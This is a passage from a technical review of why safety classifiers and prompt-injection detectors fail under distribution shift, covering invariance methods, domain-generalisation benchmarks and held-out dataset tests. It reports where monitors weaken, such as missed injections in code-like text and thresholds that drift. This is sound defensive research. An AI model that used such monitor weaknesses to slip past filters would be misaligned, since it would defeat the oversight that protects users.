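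Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the concept. They had trained each one only on examples with a single value of the concept. A sound method should not change such a classifier. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept to remove. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of association they tried except zero. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the concepts, it reduced accuracy to below 60%.

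Stopping INLP when accuracy on the main task starts to drop, as is usually advised, can still leave a classifier more dependent on the concept being removed. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. With 80% agreement between the two, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to drop, more than it had for the original classifier. Adversarial training also made a clean classifier start to use negation words.

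Kumar and colleagues kept the main classifier fixed during the main INLP experiments, so the results may overstate the damage where a retrained classifier could adapt to the new representation. Their proofs assume a fixed representation and margin-based training. The researchers expect other methods that rely on probes to fail in similar ways.

Their analysis also shows why tests for leftover context are hard to interpret. If harm and context agree in 80% of examples, a probe can recover the context 80% of the time from evidence of harm alone, even if training has removed every feature that the cue itself produces. Reducing the probe's accuracy to 50% would require removing evidence of harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the classifier's decisions depend on the cue, for example by comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier known to be clean on the groups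 where harm and context disagree.

### Matching within each class

A natural fix is to align the environments separately for harmful and harmless requests. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) does this with two adversaries, one for each class, that try to identify an example's group from its representation. If neither adversary does better than chance, the share of examples the classifier flags can still differ between groups by as much as the share of positive labels does. The lower bound on the errors therefore falls to 0, and a perfect classifier is possible again.

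A lower bound of 0 doesn't guarantee a good classifier, since the constant encoding also has one. But Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under class-conditional invariance, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the larger of the source miss rate and the source false-alarm rate. For the toy filter that uses only the content cue, both rates are 20%, so the upper bound is 40%, and the errors do sum to 40%.

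Matching within classes also corrects the estimate of the context direction, as in He and colleagues' variant of LEACE. It does not help if the context and harm directions overlap, as with the cosine of 0.6, because the cue then moves the activations partly along the harm direction within each class.

The main difficulty is getting harm labels from every environment, including deployment, where harmful requests are rare. If 1% of requests are harmful, someone has to label about 10,000 random ones to find 100 harmful examples. Labels from one month of traffic may also be of little use in the next environment.

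Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a way to do without target labels. If class-conditional invariance holds, the filter has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate in the target as in the source, so the share it flags reveals the share of harm. Suppose that its catch rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 20% and it flags 26% of new traffic. The share of harm is then

(0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%

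Developers can reweight the source examples to match each class's share of the target data before aligning the domains. In one digit experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source examples in half of the classes. DANN reached 83.2% accuracy on the target. Reweighting its alignment term with the true class shares raised this to 94.4%, which is good evidence that the mismatch in shares had caused most of the lost accuracy. In another 100 digit tasks, their method used estimated shares and beat DANN every time, by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

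For a misuse filter, the estimate would be fragile because harm is so rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the true false-alarm rate is 21% instead of 20%, the formula gives a share of about 2.7%, nearly three times too high. The method also presupposes the invariance the developer is trying to achieve. In the example with reversed labels, half of the inputs are harmful in both domains, so the estimated shares are correct and the reweighting changes nothing. The bad encoder still aligns the domains perfectly, and the classifier still misclassifies every target input. Tachet des Combes and colleagues can guarantee success if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both domains, an assumption this example violates.

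Another substitute for target labels is the classifier's own predictions. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) combines these predictions with weights on the source examples. In its tests on image datasets, the method performed much better than ordinary invariant representations when the share of each class changed strongly. But predicted labels can help only if they are mostly right. With the reversed labels, every prediction on the target would be wrong, yet the predicted classes would still match the source perfectly.

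### More environments than context cues

Even with labels in every training environment, a method can only remove cues whose relationship to the label varies across those environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. The label generates invariant features with mean y · μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment, and environmental features with mean y · μ_e, where μ_e varies by environment. All features have normally distributed noise, and the classifier receives some invertible function of them.

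If that function and the representation are linear, IRM's success depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of environmental features, d_e. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only invariant features if E is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, there is always a representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and uses environmental features but has a lower training error than that classifier, so IRM selects it over the invariant classifier.

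An example with two context cues and two environments shows how this happens. Let all noise have a standard deviation of 1, and let the evidence of harm have a mean of 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The means of the cues for harmful requests are as follows, with the opposite signs for harmless ones:

| Environment | First cue | Second cue | Sum of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
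| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each cue varies between the environments, but their sum has the same distribution in both, for harmful and for harmless requests. If half the requests in each environment are harmful, the sum satisfies all three independence conditions. It is also a better predictor in training than the evidence of harm. These are the error rates in training and in two possible new environments:

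| Classifier uses | Training | Both cues uninformative | Both cues reversed (means of −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the cues | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Both | 4% | 28% | 72% |

IRM and ordinary training of a linear classifier would both choose the classifier in the last row, so IRM has no advantage here. V-REx would accept it too, because the classifier's loss is the same in both environments. A third environment would show that the sum is not invariant if both means were 1.5, but not if both were 1, because they would still add up to 2. The number of datasets therefore overstates how much a developer can learn from them if they were assembled in similar ways.

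This requirement is weaker than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved, since it depends on the number of context features instead of the size of the input. If prompts vary in 50 independent aspects of format, language and source, 51 suitable environments would be enough. But developers usually have only a handful of datasets, and nobody knows the true number of aspects.

### Far from the training environments

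With nonlinear representations, the number of training environments no longer determines whether invariance fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features when an input's environmental features lie close to their average in some training environment, and keeps all features otherwise. The classifier on top is the one that ordinary training would produce.

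Nearly all training data fall into the first case. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the radius that counts as close, only about 4 inputs in a million fall outside it. The IRM penalty depends on the square of this share, so it is negligible, and the classifier looks invariant. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every input falls into the second case, and the classifier behaves like one trained without IRM. If the cues reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. A guard model of this kind would ignore formatting when a prompt's format is familiar but rely on it when the format is unfamiliar.

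The theorem shows that IRM's objective does not rule out such a classifier, but it does not show that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments that hardly overlap, so that the representation can memorise where each one lies. Datasets with very different prompt formats may well have this little overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues grant that IRM would generalise if the training environments covered the full range of possible environments, but they would expect ordinary training to do about as well in that case.

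### Several predictors that look invariant

Kamath and colleagues show that the practical version of IRM can fail even in a task where two environments are enough to identify every truly invariant predictor. They use a simplified version of the coloured digits in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In the test environment, colour disagrees 90% of the time. The squared errors, halved as is conventional, are:

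| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the third row is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The practical constraint only tests the effect of rescaling all the scores together. The two errors cancel in that test, so the predictor passes. More training environments don't help if colour disagrees less than 28% of the time in each. All three trained predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions because they follow shape, but the difference in their scores would affect a safety classifier whose operator sets a strict threshold or interprets the scores as probabilities.

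With real networks on the coloured digits, the practical version did about as well as ordinary training on this task. Small samples can also cause problems. When Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less, as sampling error might, only a constant guess satisfied the exact practical constraint. A softer penalty can tolerate such noise, but they know of no principled way to set its weight.

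Full IRM can also select a predictor that generalizes poorly, because it picks the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two cues, each of which can be −1, 0 or +1. Each value of a cue has the same relationship to the label in every environment, so a predictor based on either cue alone is invariant. The first cue is nonzero in two thirds of inputs in every environment. The second is nonzero in 87% of inputs in one possible training environment, but in only 7% in one possible test environment. In training, the predictor based on the second cue has a loss of 0.461, compared with 0.470 for the predictor based on the first. In the test environment, the second predictor's loss rises to 0.497, almost as bad as the 0.5 of a constant guess, while the first predictor's loss remains 0.470.

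In a misuse filter, the names of known malware could behave like the second cue. A name might indicate harm equally reliably wherever it appears but be of little use in traffic that rarely mentions it. Premise 4 then holds in its predictive sense, but premise 3 fails in deployment because the information left in the representation is no longer enough to recognise harm. Requiring the label and the representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select the first cue, but no representation can meet this requirement when the share of harmful traffic differs between environments.

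Whether a predictor that is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in new ones depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that are each described by a parameter and have finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities of these inputs and labels vary analytically with the parameter, so that their behaviour in a small range determines it everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be insufficient, because the relation between inputs and labels may start to change just outside the range they cover.

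## How reliability on unfamiliar inputs is tested

A classifier can be invariant across every training environment and still fail in a new one, so developers have to test it on inputs unlike its training data. These tests differ in what they change and what they hold fixed, and a classifier can pass one and fail another.

### Five test designs

| Test design | What changes between training and test | What stays fixed |
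|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples | Sources, topics, formats and labelling rules |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Everything that sets one dataset apart from the rest | The task, and any habits that all the datasets share |
| Leave-one-category-out | The kind of harm | Sources, formats and labelling rules |
| Controlled rewriting | Wording or format | The request and its correct label |
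| Adaptive testing | Whatever the tester decides to change after seeing the classifier's verdicts | The classifier, and the harm that the input must still request |

A random train-test split estimates accuracy on more data of the same kind. Even that estimate is too high if near-copies of a prompt end up on both sides of the split. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions, avoids this by keeping all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side.

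The leave-one-dataset-out test imitates the arrival of a new source, and the next section reports its results for prompt classifiers. If accuracy falls, the test doesn't show why, because the new dataset may differ in topic, format and labelling rules at once. Its average can also hide reliance on a shortcut. The toy filter's role-play rule classifies about 85% of requests correctly when trained on A and tested on B, and about 95% when trained on B and tested on A. The average is 90%, the same as on a random split, while the content rule gets 80%. A developer who used this test to choose between the rules would pick the shortcut, because it is weaker in B but doesn't reverse there.

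In a leave-one-category-out test, the developer withholds one category of requests from training, such as all requests about weapons, and then tests the classifier on them. This bears on premise 3 because it shows whether the classifier has learned something about harm that carries over to a new topic. The test can't expose a shortcut that works in every category. For example, if attackers use role-play openings for every kind of harm, a classifier that relies on those openings will also do well on the withheld category. The test also needs harmless requests on the withheld topic, since otherwise a classifier that flags everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

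Controlled rewriting tests counterfactual invariance directly. Deleting the role-play opening from every harmful request lowers the catch rate of the toy filter's shortcut rule from 90% to 0%, and adding it to every harmless request raises its false-alarm rate from 10% to 100%. The content rule's figures don't change. The test covers only the rewrites somebody thought of, and a careless rewrite may change the correct verdict.

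An adaptive tester uses the classifier's responses to choose the next input. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models trained to refuse, using three fixed sets of harmful prompts and five attacks, some of them adaptive. In one attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites a request against the target model. In another, a random search looks for a suffix, guided by the target's output probabilities. A third attack doesn't adapt to the target, because it optimises its suffix on a different model and then reuses it. Kumar, Smith and Yadav also counted refusals of innocent prompts, because a model that refused everything would withstand every attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model has no weaknesses, since a different search or a larger budget might find one.

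### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Most of the experience with such tests comes from image recognition, where researchers call the problem domain generalisation, which means training on several environments to do well on an unseen one. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for this, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine training methods. In one dataset, the environments are art, cartoons, photos and sketches. They tested on each environment in turn after training on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

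Someone has to choose among the 20 settings, and this choice can let information about the test environment leak into training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. One picks the setting with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training environments. Another withholds each training environment in turn and picks the setting that does best on the withheld ones. The last, which they call the oracle, picks by accuracy in the test environment itself. They don't consider the oracle a valid way to compare methods, since a developer has no labelled data from an environment that is truly unseen. The average accuracies were as follows, with the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced also shown separately:

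| Method | All datasets, training environments | All datasets, withheld environments | All datasets, oracle | Coloured digits, training environments | Coloured digits, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
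| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

Under each rule, none of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. IRM beat it by nearly 12 points on the coloured digits, but only with the oracle. Some IRM settings evidently find a classifier that relies less on colour. However, a developer who sees only the training environments has no reason to prefer those settings, because colour predicts the label well there. Premise 2 therefore depends on both the penalty and how the developer chooses its weight.

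Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that special methods can never help. Their ordinary training was also a strong baseline, with large networks and careful tuning. Except for the digit images, they also randomly cropped the training images, changed their colours and occasionally converted them to grey. They describe such image changes as a way of removing features, so their baseline already included some training for invariance.

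WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tested models on shifts that occur in practice instead of artificial ones, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or satellite images from later years. Models trained with ordinary methods did much worse in the new environments than in familiar ones, and the methods then available for handling such shifts didn't eliminate the difference.

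The rule against using the test environment is easy to break. A developer who trains ten misuse filters and reports the one that does best on the "unseen" dataset has used that dataset to choose the filter, which is oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that DomainBed's rules don't address pretrained weights, which can already contain information about the test data when the experiment begins. Safety classifiers built on a pretrained language model have the same problem if the test prompts were in the model's pretraining text.

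Recent work confirms the main finding, with some exceptions. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine types of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains of recent methods over ordinary training marginal. That description fits their results for sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. It fits less well for fault diagnosis in motors, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. A method that uses gradient reversal, as DANN does, gained only 0.5 points on the first task and 1.0 on the second. No method was reliably good. The best method on kitchen recordings with video and sound beat ordinary training by 5 points there but came last on fault diagnosis.

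### Whether the shortcuts reverse

These benchmarks may be poorly suited to showing the benefits of invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) makes the same point about standard benchmarks of this kind: a drawing's style doesn't predict what it shows, so a model gains little in ordinary training by relying on style alone. According to *Spawrious* (2023), label frequencies in the WILDS satellite images differ by region, but the test uses later images and doesn't reverse the association between region and label. The waterbird pictures, by contrast, contain a strong shortcut but no unseen environment.

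When researchers build a reversal into the test, special methods help more, though often not by much. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data. The special methods had a significant advantage only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, they remained far below a model trained on data without the shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports these accuracies on a version of the coloured digits:

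| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial removal of colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Training on grey pictures | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The best special method led by 5.5 points with the small training set but by only 1.5 points with the larger one, so adding data removed much of its advantage.

Much larger gains are possible if the developer has some data from the new environment. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several methods on three datasets with strong shortcuts. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes the poor results of methods such as DANN to marginal matching, which would also have kept the toy filter's shortcut. Its own method beat ordinary training by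 38.9 points on the waterbirds, 49.5 on hair colour in portraits and 6.6 on the coloured digits. Because that method uses unlabelled examples from the test environment, the results show what an operator could gain by adapting to new traffic, but not how a classifier would handle traffic that nobody has collected yet.

The variety of the training data also matters, as premise 1 implies. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far from the median when colour had its usual relationship to the label in the added environment, but came much closer when that relationship was reversed.

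*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) set a severe test for shortcuts by training on tissue slides in which the hospital always predicted whether a tumour was present, then testing on 1,000 slides in which hospital and tumour were unrelated. A developer could run the same kind of test with prompt format in place of the hospital. But such a test requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that most existing tests cover one task and a few known shortcuts.

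The DomainBed finding that no special method reliably beats well-tuned ordinary training still holds for changes of style. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts whose correlation with the label reverses, which matter most for a misuse filter.

### Separate shifts for prompt-injection detectors

Shire and Kim's benchmark applies several of these designs to one kind of safety classifier. A prompt injection is a text, placed in a user's message or in a document that the model reads, that tries to override the model's instructions. The main corpus has 35,000 labelled prompts, of which 3,918 form an ordinary test set. Together with the additional test sets, the benchmark contains 40,479 different prompts. Three of the additional sets concern unfamiliar or misleading inputs:

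- The domain-shift set has 2,000 prompts in medical, legal, financial and programming language, half of them injections.
- The structural-shift set has 1,998 prompts. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts and 333 injections and rewrote each in three ways: as a value in JSON (a format for structured data), with padding text around it, and with a prefix that resembles a system instruction.
- A set of 1,472 harmless prompts discusses security or instructions to a model without attacking anything. Of these, 872 come from public collections, and Shire and Kim had the other 600 written for the purpose.

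Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main corpus: two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a linear model that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs. With the threshold at 0.5, they performed as follows:

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False alarms, ordinary test | False alarms, public security prompts | False alarms, reformatted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 81.1% |
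| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 79.2% |

The last column overstates the effect of format because the reformatted harmless prompts come from the set of security prompts, and DeBERTa already flags 38% of that whole set without reformatting. If the 333 prompts are typical of the set, reformatting roughly doubled the false-alarm rate. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate was highest with the prefix (92%), followed by padding (80%) and JSON (72%). The prefix is also the most likely to change the correct verdict, and no independent annotators checked that the rewritten prompts kept their meaning.

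When the subject matter changed, the detectors failed in different ways. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of injections in programming language, compared with 99% or more in the other three domains, but it raised few false alarms on programming text. The word-frequency detector caught 97% of injections in legal language but flagged 25% of harmless legal texts. Averaging the results across domains would hide both problems.

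Shire and Kim also tried to repair the detectors by adding 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Smaller additions did no better. A developer who tested the repair only on prompts written like the new training examples would conclude that it had worked. Whether training on public prompts as well would help remains untested.

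The benchmark doesn't include an adaptive tester. DeBERTa caught about 99% of injections disguised by swapped or invisible characters, but the training data contained the same kinds of disguise.

### Thresholds and false alarms

DeBERTa's AUC on the ordinary test is 0.998 despite these false alarms, because the test contains few prompts of the difficult kind and because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator would use. For example, one filter might score 95% of harmful requests above every harmless request and the other 5% below all of them. A second might score 5% of harmless requests above every harmful request and the other 95% below all of them. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches 95% of the harmful requests and the second catches none.

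F1 is no better a guide, because it depends on the share of attacks in the test. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa's results imply that it catches about 99% of injections in the ordinary test, where roughly half the prompts are injections. If only 100 of 100,000 requests were injections, it would flag about 99 of them, along with about 1,240 harmless requests. Precision would drop to 7%, much as in the earlier example of rare harm, and F1 would fall from 0.988 to 0.14. If 5% of the harmless requests also resembled the public security prompts, those 4,995 requests would produce about 1,570 false alarms. The total number of false alarms would rise to about 2,750, and fewer than 4% of all alarms would be correct.

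The same threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate in a new environment. In the earlier example of a probe that reads a context direction, a shift in context raised every score by 1.2 standard deviations, which increased the false-alarm rate from 1% to 13%. Because every score rose by the same amount, the AUC within the new environment was the same as before.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found this problem in activation probes for an AI agent. After the agent read a tool result containing an injected instruction, the probes had to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. Thresholds meant to cause false alarms in at most 10% of cases caused them in 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of at least 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the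 thresholds. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 but, with a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. These two results are not directly comparable, because the AUC is based on single attempts while each case combines up to ten, and 38 cases is a small sample.

Combining attempts also raises the false-alarm rate. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks should therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task.

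Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. If the operator uses the highest score among m independent harmless cases as the threshold, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only when all m cases miss the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. The operator therefore needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. At the same confidence, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent cases, so the procedure set no threshold. Even with enough cases, the guarantee applies only to traffic with the same distribution as those cases.

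To find out whether a shift has damaged a classifier's ranking or only moved its scores, a tester can compare catch rates at the same false-alarm rate before and after the shift. The tester adjusts the threshold on harmless inputs from the new environment until the false-alarm rate returns to its original level, such as 1%, and then measures the catch rate. For the shifted probe, the catch rate would be 37%, as it was before the shift, so the ranking is intact and a new threshold solves the problem. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, an operator can estimate the new threshold from unlabelled traffic if the share of harmful inputs is far below the intended false-alarm rate.

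Classifiers should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. PromptGuard 2, a more general safety classifier that Shire and Kim also tested, flagged 15% of the harmless security prompts, while DeBERTa flagged 38%. But PromptGuard 2 caught only 37% of the injections in the ordinary test, so these figures don't show which detector is better. When both small language models had a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary prompts, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of injections and DistilBERT caught 96.3%. Matching the rates can require a threshold that the operator may not have known in advance, so testers should also report results at the original threshold.

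Changing the threshold would not fix DeBERTa's false alarms on the security prompts. In one training run, it scored 32% of them above 0.9, as it would clear attacks. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test, its lowest false-alarm rate on the public security prompts averaged 22.6%.

### Measuring the size of a shift

An operator can measure how much new traffic differs from the training data, without any harm labels, by training a second classifier to tell the two apart. The method needs equal numbers of inputs from each source. It also needs separate test examples, because a flexible classifier could memorise its training examples. If the classifier's accuracy on the test examples is a, the total variation distance between the two sources is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. The previous section used the same distance to compare representations.

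The second classifier's scores can also help correct for the shift. If it gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the new traffic, and its probabilities are accurate, the prompt is four times as common in that traffic as in the training data. Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by this kind of ratio. The ratio of input frequencies is sufficient under covariate shift.

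The size of a shift does not determine how many errors it causes. Suppose role-play openings go from appearing in 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones to appearing in 10% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones. The toy filter's shortcut rule is then wrong 90% of the time. But a shift classifier that reads only the opening does no better than guessing, because half of all requests have a role-play opening both before and after the change. One that also reads the content cue is right 74% of the time. If users instead began to wrap every request in JSON, a shift classifier would be right every time, even if the filter ignored the wrapping and so made no new errors.

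Shire and Kim found a similar mismatch. A text classifier correctly identified which public collection a harmless security prompt came from 79% of the time, little better than the 76% it would get by always naming the largest collection. Yet DeBERTa's false-alarm rates on the same collections ranged from 5% to 37%.

With harm labels, a tester can look for shifts within each class. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) measures such shifts by training a classifier for each label to predict the environment from the representation, then subtracting the accuracy of guessing. In the reversed toy environment, a shift classifier limited to harmful requests would be right 90% of the time, which would reveal the change. But this test, like matching within each class, requires labelled harmful requests from the new environment.

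## What tests of monitors and misuse filters have found

Published classifiers of malicious prompts often reach an AUC above 0.99 on random splits of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much of that performance remains on a dataset excluded from training, then tested seven ways to recover what was lost.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections hidden in emails, code or tool results. Most of the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions, questions and office emails. The main classifier is a linear probe on a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin merged one very small dataset with a near-identical larger one, leaving 17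 datasets to hold out one at a time.

The table compares this test with five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets together before splitting them:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

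The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. The true gaps may also be slightly larger for Gemma and Qwen, because Fomin picked the layer for those models by accuracy on the held-out datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about this kind of oracle selection.

Part of the gap may come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking. The held-out AUC pools the scores of 17 different probes, so it falls if one probe gives higher scores overall than another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Gemma's held-out AUC was slightly higher than Llama's, yet with the threshold at 0.5, a probe on Gemma's activations classified only 68.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for Llama. But the ranking also got worse. Within single held-out datasets that contain both classes, Llama's AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

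For six datasets with an official test split, Fomin compared accuracy on that split with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
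| enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. The first column's results don't predict which datasets would cause trouble. The effect of the choice of language model is just as hard to predict. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. With Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, it caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer.

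Eleven of the 17 datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. This shortcut is easy to learn, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

The test was lenient in two respects. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so some "unseen" prompts had already appeared in the training data. Some datasets also closely resemble others in the collection. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of direct harmful requests, and when Fomin held out the two together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

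### Whether the probe uses the dataset's identity

Using the same activations, a linear classifier correctly identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for uniform guessing. The harm probe could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it relies on one. Many of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so evidence of harm itself helps identify the source.

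To look for reliance on shortcuts more directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features that are easier to interpret. Most of these features are zero for any given token. Fomin trained a probe on the features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset cut its weight by at least half. One feature was much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, but it kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

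By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama, and 22 of 50 were in Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. In Llama, 14% of the features count as shortcuts if they must lose at least 70% of their weight to qualify, and 56% do if they must lose at least 30%.

Removing all 14 shortcut features from Llama's probe changed the AUC by just 0.1 points, probably because the remaining features carry much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

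### Seven attempts to close the gap

The seven fixes had these effects on the held-out datasets:

| Fix | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |
| DANN, with the dataset as the environment | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Weighting examples by 1/√(size of their dataset) | −0.5 |
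| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weighting examples by 1/(size of their dataset) | −1.0 |
| Projecting out 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they appear to be changes in accuracy. Fomin describes the DANN result as aggregate accuracy and reports separate changes for datasets that contain only malicious prompts, for which AUC is undefined. A fairer comparison is with the accuracy gap in the table of six datasets, which averages 14 points and makes the fixes look even weaker. The best result also came from a different language model, so it isn't evidence about the gap for Llama.

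DANN's effect on accuracy varied widely around its average. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset of injections and fell by 9 on the password attacks. Fomin found no settings that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds. The theory predicts this difficulty, because DANN pushes towards marginal invariance while the share of malicious prompts is 0% in five datasets and 100% in six.

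The projection is the most informative of the seven. Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify the dataset and removed the 16 directions it used most. A linear classifier needs at most 16 independent directions to separate 17 datasets, so this removed everything that classifier relied on. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the damage came from which directions were removed, not how many.

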